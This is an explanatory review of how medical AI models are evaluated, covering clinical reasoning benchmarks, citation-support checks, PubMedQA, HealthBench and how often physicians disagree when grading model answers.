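A low overall score doesn't show where a model's reasoning went wrong. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) split clinical reasoning into stages in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their benchmark has 1,536 items in Chinese, and each criterion that makes a medical claim links to the supporting passage in a guideline or other source.

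The ten systems tested, including GPT-5.6-sol and OpenEvidence, correctly answered 97.5% to 99.7% of the multiple-choice questions about the guidelines. They earned 29.2% to 65.8% of the available points on short written cases that stated the clinical question, and 18.2% to 44.7% on 365 real laboratory reports, where they had to identify the problem themselves. A system received no points for any item on which it made a serious safety error.

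The laboratory reports have six stages. One of them concerns the risk of liver scarring in fatty liver disease, and an invented patient of this kind shows what each stage requires. A 58-year-old with a fatty liver has an AST of 62 and an ALT of 71 (two liver enzymes, both raised) and a platelet count of 165. Doctors can combine these in an index called FIB-4:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT) = (58 × 62) / (165 × √71) ≈ 2.6

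Guidelines commonly treat a value below 1.3 as low risk and one above 2.67 as high risk. This patient falls in between, so the usual next step is a scan that measures liver stiffness.

| Stage | In the invented case | Mean score | Range across the ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the important findings | Notice the raised enzymes | 77.0% | 58.3–88.0% |
| Calculate | Work out FIB-4 | 39.2% | 19.1–62.4% |
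| Match the evidence | State the rule and name a source for it | 16.5% | 9.0–34.4% |
| Apply the evidence | Place the patient between the two thresholds | 36.6% | 20.7–70.2% |
| Recommend | Advise the stiffness scan | 16.0% | 8.2–24.6% |
| Avoid listed serious errors | Don't present 2.6 as proof of severe scarring | 95.5% | 92.6–98.2% |

The 16.5% for matching evidence is the least fair of these scores. To earn those points, a model had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt only asked it to interpret the case. Every system scored higher on applying the evidence than on matching it, so the models sometimes used a rule correctly without naming its source. The prompt's wording may also have lowered the scores for recommendations.

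The low scores for calculating and applying are harder to excuse, since a model that can recall the guideline should be able to use it, but this evidence also has gaps. An automated grader marked the answers. It agreed well with three physicians overall, but the grader and the physicians were both least consistent on whether a model had applied the evidence properly. Longer answers also scored higher, by about 6 points per 1,000 characters in a test with two of the models. Zhao and colleagues did not have doctors take the test, and a busy doctor reading the same report might well leave out the calculation and the source too.

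In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (September 2026), Guo, Du and colleagues gave China's qualifying exam for prenatal ultrasound to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4 and two physicians. On 20 questions that each described a patient, the models scored 60% to 70%, and a chief physician with over 15 years of experience scored 95%. The researchers conclude that models are good at recalling knowledge but not ready to reason on their own, though the study shows less about reasoning than its title suggests.

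The other results don't fit that conclusion well. The second physician, with five to eight years of experience, scored only 65% on the same 20 questions. On 47 questions in which new information arrives as the case develops, the models scored 89% to 96%, level with the chief physician and well above the less experienced physician's 77%. Those questions surely require reasoning too. The 25-point gap between the chief physician and Grok-4 amounts to five questions. Nobody read the models' rationales, so the study doesn't explain why one experienced specialist did better on one type of question.

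### Changing one's mind by the right amount

In the heart failure case, a laboratory result should have changed the diagnosis. Medical schools can test the ability to revise a judgment in light of new information with script concordance testing. The examinee reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns a new fact and rates its effect from −2 (much less likely or suitable) to +2 (much more). There is no single right answer, so a rating earns credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose it. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, for example, used the ratings of 13 geriatricians as its scoring key.

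Suppose a 70-year-old has a cough and a fever, and the proposed diagnosis is pneumonia. The new fact is that the chest X-ray is clear. This makes pneumonia less likely but doesn't exclude it, because an early infection may not show. In the usual scoring method, the most popular rating earns one full point and the others earn a share of it:

credit = experts who chose this rating / experts who chose the most popular rating

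| Rating | Experts (of 13) | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| −1 | 8 | 8/8 = 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

A model that treats the clear X-ray as nearly decisive and answers −2 has the direction right but earns only a small part of the point. The method therefore penalizes overconfidence, which an ordinary multiple-choice question can't detect.

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark in NEJM AI with 750 such questions from ten datasets, according to PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. The models, which included versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, often did worse than senior residents (doctors in the last years of specialist training). AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. The models gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to revise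 their conclusions when the patient's information changed. Some training meant to make models more helpful made the overconfidence worse, according to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*.

These models are now more than a year old. The scoring key also records the panel's opinions, so a model loses credit for disagreeing with the panel even when the panel is wrong. Results differed on a test with an outside standard, which compared estimates of the probability of a disease, before and after a patient's test result, with reference values from the medical literature. The estimates of the 553 doctors and other practitioners who had taken it varied much more than those of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview. The test had only five cases, but it suggests that people are not especially good at this kind of reasoning either.

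### Where the models reasoned better than doctors

That test was one of six experiments in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, including McCoy, published in *Science* in April 2026. Five of the experiments tested o1-preview, and the sixth tested its successor, o1. Both models date from 2024.

In one experiment, two physicians scored written reasoning on 20 teaching cases, using a ten-point scale for documenting clinical reasoning. o1-preview earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses. Attending physicians, who have completed their training, had earned one on 28 of 80, and residents on 16 of 72. The two raters gave the same score 79 times out of 80. On five cases about patient management, o1-preview's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors who could consult their usual resources.

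These results are very different from GPT-4V's flawed rationales. One reason is that the cases were text only, and GPT-4V's main problem had been describing images. Another is that the scale gives higher scores for writing everything down, which takes a doctor much longer than a model. Despite its perfect scores, o1-preview was not clearly better at listing the diagnoses that are too dangerous to miss. Its list of possible diagnoses included a median of 92% of these, which was not significantly more than the doctors had listed. On six older diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and doctors with their usual resources scored 74%, but this difference was not significant either.

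The sixth experiment used 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's stay, o1 and two attending physicians listed possible diagnoses from the information in the medical record. Two other attending physicians rated the lists without knowing who had written them. Asked to guess whether each came from a person or an AI, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%, so the blinding worked. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

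| Point in the stay | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is the best-designed comparison in the study because the doctors and the model worked on the same patients and were scored by the same raters. In most of the other experiments, the doctors' scores came from earlier publications, which may have marked them differently. In the Substack critique *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that this inflates the gap between the model and the doctors, and notes that the model's lead was no longer statistically significant by the time of admission. The emergency result has its own weaknesses, since it involves only two doctors and the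 raters gave identical scores just 54% of the time (kappa 0.51).

A model can do poorly at the start of a case by an examiner's standard and still do better than the doctor on duty, so the lead at triage does not necessarily contradict another study from April 2026. In that study, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 cases. Medical Economics reported that the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but failed to give an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. They did worst at the start of a case, when little is known. Doctors also find that stage hard. In the Boston study, o1 was 14 points less accurate at triage than at admission, and the two physicians were each at least 20 points less accurate.

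In October 2026, Science published a Microsoft study in which case information was revealed gradually. The system, MAI-DxO, starts with little information, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, contrasted this with exam questions, saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

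On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Letting physicians use references made this comparison fairer than the one Microsoft announced in 2025, in which an earlier version scored 85% and doctors who could not look anything up scored 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. But the doctors were still generalists working alone, and a hospital would send most cases this difficult to a specialist or a team.

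MAI-DxO gets its result partly by checking its own reasoning. One underlying model plays five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the diagnosis the others favor. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) recounts a case from the paper of a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on a nerve disorder, ordered a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, tested the patient's vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy. Like the models in the heart failure case, GPT-5 had settled on an early idea and did not revise it. The case suggests that a better procedure can correct this mistake without a better model.

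### Whether a bad rationale matters when the answer is right

Patients benefit from a correct diagnosis even when the reasoning behind it is faulty. If GPT-4V was as accurate as physicians working from memory, one could argue that its errors in describing images were harmless.

A doctor who is unsure of an answer has to decide whether to believe the model, and often can check only its rationale. GPT-4V correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions that the physicians got wrong when answering from memory. It could have helped doctors most on those 36 questions, but they would also have depended most on its explanation. A visible mistake in the image description could easily lead a doctor to reject a correct answer.

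A rationale helps a doctor judge whether an answer is right only if flaws are more common in the rationales for wrong answers than in those for right ones. Suppose doctors spotted a flaw in the rationales for 34 of GPT-4V's 38 wrong answers and 60 of its 169 right ones. Of the 94 answers with a flawed rationale, 64% would be right, compared with 96% of the other 113. A doctor who spotted a flaw would then have good reason to look the question up, but not to discard the answer. A doctor with a real patient would also catch fewer mistakes than the physicians in the study, who had the official explanation.

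A second argument is that a model may be right by luck and get a similar case wrong. Jin and colleagues describe a question about pupils that hardly react to light but still narrow when the patient looks at something close. GPT-4V chose the right diagnosis but gave no sound reason for ruling out Argyll Robertson pupil, which has the same sign and is typically caused by syphilis. The same reasoning could lead to the wrong diagnosis in a patient with syphilis, and an infection that antibiotics can treat would continue to damage the nervous system.

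This second argument assumes that the rationale shows how the model reached its answer, which may not be true. GPT-4V described the image before choosing an answer, so the description could have influenced the choice. But in 46 cases, the description was flawed and the choice was still right. In some, the flaw was probably too small to matter. In others, the model must have relied on something else, such as the text of the question or a feature of the image it didn't mention. A model can also write sound reasoning when its answer comes from a memorized exam question.

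Reviewers who grade rationales are therefore grading the text a model writes. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a new rating scale, REACT-AI. It states that the scale measures the quality of the reasoning a model writes out, not whether that reasoning matches what the model computed. The scale has 13 parts and describes the behavior that earns each score. The researchers plan to use it on six models, each with and without extended thinking (extra written reasoning before the answer), and to compare the models with medical students and a panel of experts. They expect results in winter 2027.

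Grading a model's written explanation is still worthwhile because doctors read it and act on it. A false statement about a scan can mislead a doctor even if it played no part in the model's choice of answer. But a good grade for the explanation is weak evidence that the model will be right about the next patient. To test that, reviewers would have to change the case, for instance by giving the patient with the unreactive pupils a history of syphilis, and see whether the model changes its diagnosis.

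## Questions about medical research: whether the sources support the answers

A model's rationale may be a poor guide to how it reached its answer, but a doctor can check whether the sources it cites support the answer. This matters most for questions about medical research, where a model can make a plausible claim and cite a real study that doesn't support it. PubMedQA, the best-known benchmark for such questions, doesn't test for this, because the model is given the abstract and only has to answer yes, no or maybe.

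### What the PubMedQA key can test

One PubMedQA question is whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. The abstract describes patients at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. Atrial fibrillation developed in 16% of those who had taken statins and 33% of those who hadn't (p = 0.005), so the answer in the key is "yes".

Jin and colleagues, who built the benchmark, labeled an answer "yes" if the paper found a significant difference between the groups and "no" if it didn't. They used "maybe" when the answer depended on the circumstances or held for only some of the treatments in the question. They concede that "maybe" would strictly fit most research questions, but say that labeling them that way would make the task trivial. The answer key therefore tests whether a model can read a study's results, but not whether a doctor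 should act on them. In a sample of 200 items, 96.5% required reasoning about numbers.

Even the M.D. candidate who could read the papers' conclusions matched only 90.4% of the final labels, and the one who couldn't matched 78.0%. Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of the labels are wrong, by halving the product of the two candidates' error rates (0.5 × 0.22 × 0.096 ≈ 0.011). This assumes the candidates erred independently, but a confusing abstract could easily have misled both, so the true figure is probably higher.

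Researchers often call a score of 78.0% on PubMedQA human expert performance, although it comes from one medical student. Recent systems score slightly higher. In *PubMed Reasoner* (2026), a system that searches PubMed for evidence scored 78.32%, a lead of less than two questions on a 500-question test. The highest score on Wizwand's leaderboard *Question Answering on PubMedQA (Accuracy and ECE)* is 82.2%, for Gemini 3 Pro in April 2026.

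Much higher scores usually come from a different set of questions. *DocTalk* (2026) reports 94.3% accuracy for a small medical model on a yes/no version of PubMedQA, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 92.8%. It probably used the 211,300 questions that Jin and colleagues generated automatically from article titles, which have the same share of "yes" answers. A 2019 model trained on that set scored 96.5% on it. Macro-F1 is more informative than accuracy here, because always answering "yes" earns only 48.1%.

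### Checking each statement against its source

In practice, medical AI gives doctors and patients several paragraphs with references. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a reference. The first is whether the source exists, which is all a working link can show. The other two are whether the source supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and what they intend to do.

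SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2025) automatically checks whether sources support medical answers. It generates medical questions, collects an LLM's answers with their sources, splits each answer into statements, and has an LLM judge whether the cited web pages support each statement. According to the summary in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), half or more of the answers were not fully supported. Some answers with valid links were not fully supported even when the model had looked up sources before answering.

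An answer is fully supported only if every statement in it is, so the share of fully supported answers can be much lower than the share of supported statements. For example, if 90% of statements are supported and the rest are scattered at random, an answer with seven statements has a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance of being fully supported. In both measures, an unsupported dose counts the same as an unsupported remark about how common a disease is.

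Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter check on newer models. They put 222 questions, which an LLM had generated from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, to 14 models. Each model received the same guideline sections and had to follow every clinical claim with a word-for-word quote. Software checked that the quote really appeared in the cited section, and an LLM judged whether the quotes alone supported every point of the claim. Where they supported only part of it, the LLM searched the rest of the supplied text for the missing evidence. These are the results for six of the models:

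| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Fully supported by the quotes | Fully supported by the quotes or the other supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 advised counseling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quote supported the drug, dose and purpose, but didn't mention the 12 weeks. Twelve weeks is a common starting point, so the advice is probably sound, but a doctor can't confirm the timing from the quote. Most of the shortfall in support came from quotes like this one, which supported only part of a claim. Of about 7,000 claims with a genuine quote, only two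 contradicted the quote.

Some less common faults are more worrying. In 293 claims, a model stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did, and in 115 it extended a statement to patients the guideline hadn't mentioned. These errors can change a treatment and are hard to notice because the quote is real and on the right subject.

The test was also easier than ordinary use, because the answer to every question was in the guidelines. Two researchers from the computer science and nursing team at Johns Hopkins University checked the LLM's verdicts on 70 claims and agreed closely with them (kappa 0.86 and 0.81). Telling the models to support every point of a claim improved most of their results, so the scores partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

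Doctors are sometimes more lenient than an automated judge. For *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians judged whether 300 claims followed from the evidence cited for them, and their verdicts matched GPT-5.5's 91.3% of the time (kappa 0.82). Most disagreements concerned claims that required a small medical inference, of which the physicians accepted 82% and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. In one example, the source advises against a drug when a patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the claim is that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no change in dose. The claim may well be true, but the source doesn't establish it, because some drugs need a lower dose at eGFR levels well above the cutoff for avoiding them. A doctor who accepts the claim is therefore relying partly on their own knowledge.

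### Doctors choose between two answers

Doctors can also judge whether an answer about research is useful, which can't be determined by checking whether the sources support it. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025), doctors compared answers from GPT-4o with those from two medical models made by John Snow Labs. The company also produced the study, and its models won most of the comparisons.

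Doctors wrote 500 new cases to avoid testing models on questions from their training data. About a quarter of the cases were on biomedical research. In a typical research question, the model was given an article and asked what a particular blood marker is used for. The raters were a professor of human pathophysiology, a neurologist and a blood cancer specialist. They compared pairs of answers, shown in random order without model names, on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. They could prefer one answer, call the two equal or reject both. Ordinary pairwise comparison lacks the option to reject both, so a bad answer can win if the other is worse.

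On the research questions, the raters preferred the smaller John Snow Labs model to GPT-4o on factuality by what Kocaman calls a substantial margin, but often found the two equally relevant. The results for the other tasks are more precise:

| Task | Dimension | John Snow Labs' smaller model preferred | GPT-4o preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing clinical text | Factuality | 47% | 25% |
| Summarizing clinical text | Clinical relevance | 48% | 25% |
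| Summarizing clinical text | Conciseness | 42% | 25% |
| Extracting facts from patient notes | Factuality | 35% | 24% |

According to the paper's summary, doctors preferred the company's model "45% to 92% more often". The 92% comes from the model's best result, where doctors preferred it in 48% of comparisons and the alternative in 25%, so even there it won slightly less than half. On open-ended medical questions without a supplied text, it led by 5 points on factuality and did not beat GPT-4o on clinical relevance.

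The raters agreed little about factuality, which matters most for research questions. Kocaman measured agreement on a subset of cases with the intraclass correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For factuality, the single-rater values ranged from −0.10 to 0.14, depending on the method. When the same doctors repeated the task two weeks later, they gave the same verdict about 83% of the time. Because they were fairly consistent with themselves, their disagreement suggests that they had different standards for what counts as factual. All of them rated every case regardless of specialty, so some may also have missed errors that a specialist would have caught.

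The raters agreed most about conciseness, but Kocaman notes that the company may have trained its models to be brief. The paper calls the raters external contractors in one place and employees in another, and says they had worked with the company before. Blinding reduces the risk of bias from that relationship, but the company still chose the tasks, the dimensions and the competitor. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is of little help in choosing between current models. The disagreement about factuality is the more lasting finding, since a newer model wouldn't resolve it.

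### Google's AI Overviews

A cheap citation check could replace some of the doctors' work if answers with good citations also tended to be accurate. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested for this link in *Does the Citation Matter?*, using AI Overviews, the summaries by Google's Gemini model that appear above search results. Between September 16 and 18, 2026, they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with marking criteria written by physicians. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them.

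An automated classifier compared the statements with the pages they cited. It could score 12,175 of them and judged 47.1% supported. Two people then checked 100 statements, each judging a different set, and found the classifier too strict. It had recognized 76.1% of the statements they considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported (its specificity). Agnoli and colleagues used these rates to correct the estimate:

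corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The sources supported about 57% of the cited statements, with a confidence interval from 45% to 69%. One Gemini overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which was not in any of the cited pages. Of all the statements in the overviews, cited or not, 20.8% were factual claims without a source.

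The coders had no clinical expertise. They could see that a page doesn't mention keeping a child awake, but deciding whether a claim about a drug follows from a statement about kidney function takes clinical knowledge. The correction treats the coders' judgments as the truth, so it can't remove errors they made for lack of that knowledge.

The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness when GPT-4.1 marked them against the physicians' criteria. Better-supported overviews did not have higher combined scores for accuracy and completeness (the correlation was 0.01), and overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%).

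Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the cited pages may be out of date, that Gemini may rely more on its training than on the pages, or that it may write the answer first and look for matching sources afterwards. Another possible explanation is that a citation check covers only what an answer contains, so it can't detect missing content. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and stated errors accounted for the other 11%. The classifier's mistakes would also hide a weak relationship, and a very weak one (0.06) did appear among shorter questions.

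Citation support predicted accuracy in a test with doctors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an answer and sources from CORA, a system that retrieves medical texts before answering. The physicians judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Where a majority found at least one supporting source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% where they found none. The questions were multiple-choice, so the test didn't measure whether answers were complete. The physicians also worked in the field, and their view of the sources may have depended partly on whether they already thought the answer was right, although they were told to judge the two separately.

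### What a doctor has to judge

With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the citations also led some of them to accept its wrong answers. Among physicians who had first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from CORA, 23 of 25 kept their own answer if they thought the sources didn't support CORA's, compared with only 8 of 23 if they thought the sources did. The difference is large, though both groups were small.

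An answer can match its source and still be wrong if the source concerns a different treatment or patient. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, tested four older models on 85 questions about German guidelines for stroke and narrowed neck arteries. A neurologist and a neuroradiologist rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Access to the guidelines raised GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 70.6%. But of the four models' 50 wrong answers with the guidelines, 40 came from retrieving a wrong or incomplete passage. Some passages concerned surgery to clear an artery when the question was about placing a stent, or the reverse. A faithful summary of such a passage could pass a citation check, but a specialist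 would see that it answers a different question.

Even when a cited study is on the right subject, someone must still judge whether its findings apply to the patient, as the statin study in PubMedQA shows. Suppose a patient is about to have bypass surgery and a heart valve replacement in the same operation, and a model says that taking statins beforehand halves the risk of atrial fibrillation. The model cites the study, which found atrial fibrillation in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who did not. The claim would pass a citation check, and it matches the correct answer in PubMedQA, which is "yes".

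A doctor who read the study would notice that it excluded patients having valve surgery, so it offers no direct evidence about this patient. It also covered only about 200 patients at a single hospital and compared people already taking statins with people who weren't. The two groups may have differed in other ways that affect heart rhythm, such as the other drugs they took. Before starting a statin for this purpose, the doctor would want to know whether randomized trials had found the same benefit in similar patients. The doctor would also consider whether the patient needs a statin for cholesterol anyway, since the study's weakness would then hardly matter.

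## HealthBench: physicians write the marking criteria and often disagree

Agnoli and colleagues marked Google's AI Overviews using criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation in place of an answer key, and an automated grader uses it to mark every model's answer. The physicians only have to write the rubrics once, so testing more models costs little.

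OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The conversations range from chest pain scares to routine check-ups, and each ends with a message that the model has to answer. TechRound reports 48,562 marking criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and OpenAI uses its own model, GPT-4.1, to check whether an answer meets it.

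### From criteria to a score

A criterion with positive points describes something a good answer should contain. A criterion with negative points describes a mistake, so an answer "meets" it by making that mistake. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's scoring rule, which compares the total for the criteria met with the highest possible total:

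score = points for all criteria met, including penalties / sum of all positive points

Suppose a mother writes that her two-year-old fell off a chair an hour ago, hit his head and has vomited three times since. She asks whether he can go to bed. An invented rubric for this conversation has four criteria, and a model's answer meets three of them:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to take him to hospital now | +8 | Yes |
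| Asks whether he lost consciousness | +5 | No |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| Suggests aspirin for the pain | −6 | Yes |

score = (8 + 3 − 6) / (8 + 5 + 3) = 5/16 ≈ 0.31

An answer that only asked, in medical jargon, whether the boy had lost consciousness would also score 5/16. That answer leaves him at home, while the earlier one sends him to hospital but recommends a drug that can make bleeding worse. A doctor would want to know which of the two a model had written, but the score doesn't distinguish them.

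The weights are also a matter of judgment. If the physician who wrote the rubric had assigned −10 points to recommending aspirin, the answer that recommended it would have scored 0.06.

### Physicians take the test

When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, xAI's Grok 3 scored 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 52%. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%. GPT-5 later reached 67.2%, according to an OpenAI chart. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, GPT-5 scored 46.2% and GPT-4o scored 0%.

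OpenAI also had physicians write answers to the conversations. Physicians who worked without AI scored lowest, The Decoder reports. Those who started from answers by September 2024 models could improve them by editing. By April 2025, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians' answers.

OpenAI concedes that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. A rubric with ten criteria also favors long answers. A doctor who writes three sentences with the most urgent advice loses points for every criterion they don't cover, even if they would help a frightened parent more than a longer answer.

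GPT-4.1 marked its own answers in this comparison, so it may have favored them. But physicians also get low marks from other physicians. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark from the technology company Alibaba with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria per case. Physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met 10 of the 30 criteria (34%), so physicians who write a rubric evidently list far more than their colleagues put into an answer. The 11 models tested met 40% to 52% of the criteria, even though the automated grader that marked them was stricter than physicians and the team had removed cases on which earlier models did well.

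OpenAI later had a panel of physicians, instead of an automated grader, compare answers from several generations of models with answers written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), which covers 3,500 reviewed answers, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality it judged, including accuracy and completeness. The panel also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed. OpenAI ran this study on its own model, but bias in the automated grader can't explain the result.

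### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests work that clinicians might give to an AI. Its 525 tasks cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. On the same day, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot that can search medical sources and is free to verified clinicians in the US. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

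| Who answered | Score, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (running GPT-5.4) | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 on its own | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The physicians again had unlimited time and internet access. About a third of the tasks come from sessions in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural share. This selection should have helped the physicians, since nobody chose tasks for being hard for doctors.

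The rubrics are much shorter than those in the original HealthBench. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, count 1,135 criteria for the 525 tasks, or about two per task. A single verdict by the grader can therefore decide most of a task's score.

In September 2026, OpenAI published newer scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model of that name:

| Model | Score, September 2026 |
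|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

These scores are adjusted for answer length, so they may not be directly comparable with those from April. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5, which is weaker on this test. This may have lowered Fable 5.1's score.

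OpenAI built both the test and the product that came first in it. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 11 points higher than the model it runs on, and The Decoder notes that nobody knows how much of this comes from the clinical features and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. The product could have an advantage even if it never saw the questions. OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries review its models' answers and describe what a good answer looks like. Those figures match the group that created the original HealthBench. If largely the same physicians shaped both the product and the test, the product will have learned their preferences, which other physicians may not entirely share.

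Some facts count against this suspicion. OpenAI has published the questions and rubrics, so its competitors can run the test themselves. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* also lets outsiders run the original version in another testing framework. OpenAI's models also rank at the top of Medmarks and of Stanford's MedHELM, which OpenAI did not make. In OpenAI's own September results, a competitor's model finished only 2.5 points behind GPT-6 Astra and narrowly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had doctors test ChatGPT for Clinicians before its release, but the company ran that review too. The rise in scores since 2025 is probably real, but when a company runs the test itself, a lead of two or three points for its own model is weak evidence that the model is better.

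### How often physicians disagree, and about what

HealthBench's scores are based on the assumption that physicians would agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. To test this, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians. Each judgment was a yes or no on whether one answer met one criterion.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed the judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, treating each combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion as a case. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the 29,511 cases. In 22.5% of all cases, at least one physician said yes and at least one said no.

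These judgments cover only 34 of HealthBench's criteria, all general ones that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer is free of factual errors. Physicians had already agreed that these criteria were relevant to the conversations being judged. Doctors might agree more often on a specific criterion such as "suggests aspirin for the pain", which leaves less to interpretation. Most of the benchmark's criteria are specific, but the data don't show whether doctors agree more often on them.

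Borgohain and Mariathas calculated how much of the variance in the yes-or-no judgments is explained by differences between physicians, how much by differences between criteria, and how much remains unexplained.

The identity of the physician explains only 2.4% of the variation. It would explain more if some physicians were habitually strict and others lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Organizers therefore can't resolve the disagreement by excluding strict raters.

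The criterion explains 15.8% of the variation in whether physicians judge it met, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. It explains only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. They disagreed in 30.0% of cases on criteria about asking the user for missing information and in 19.2% of cases on those about expressing uncertainty, with the other groups in between. Rewriting the most contentious criteria might help a little, but physicians disagreed fairly often in every group.

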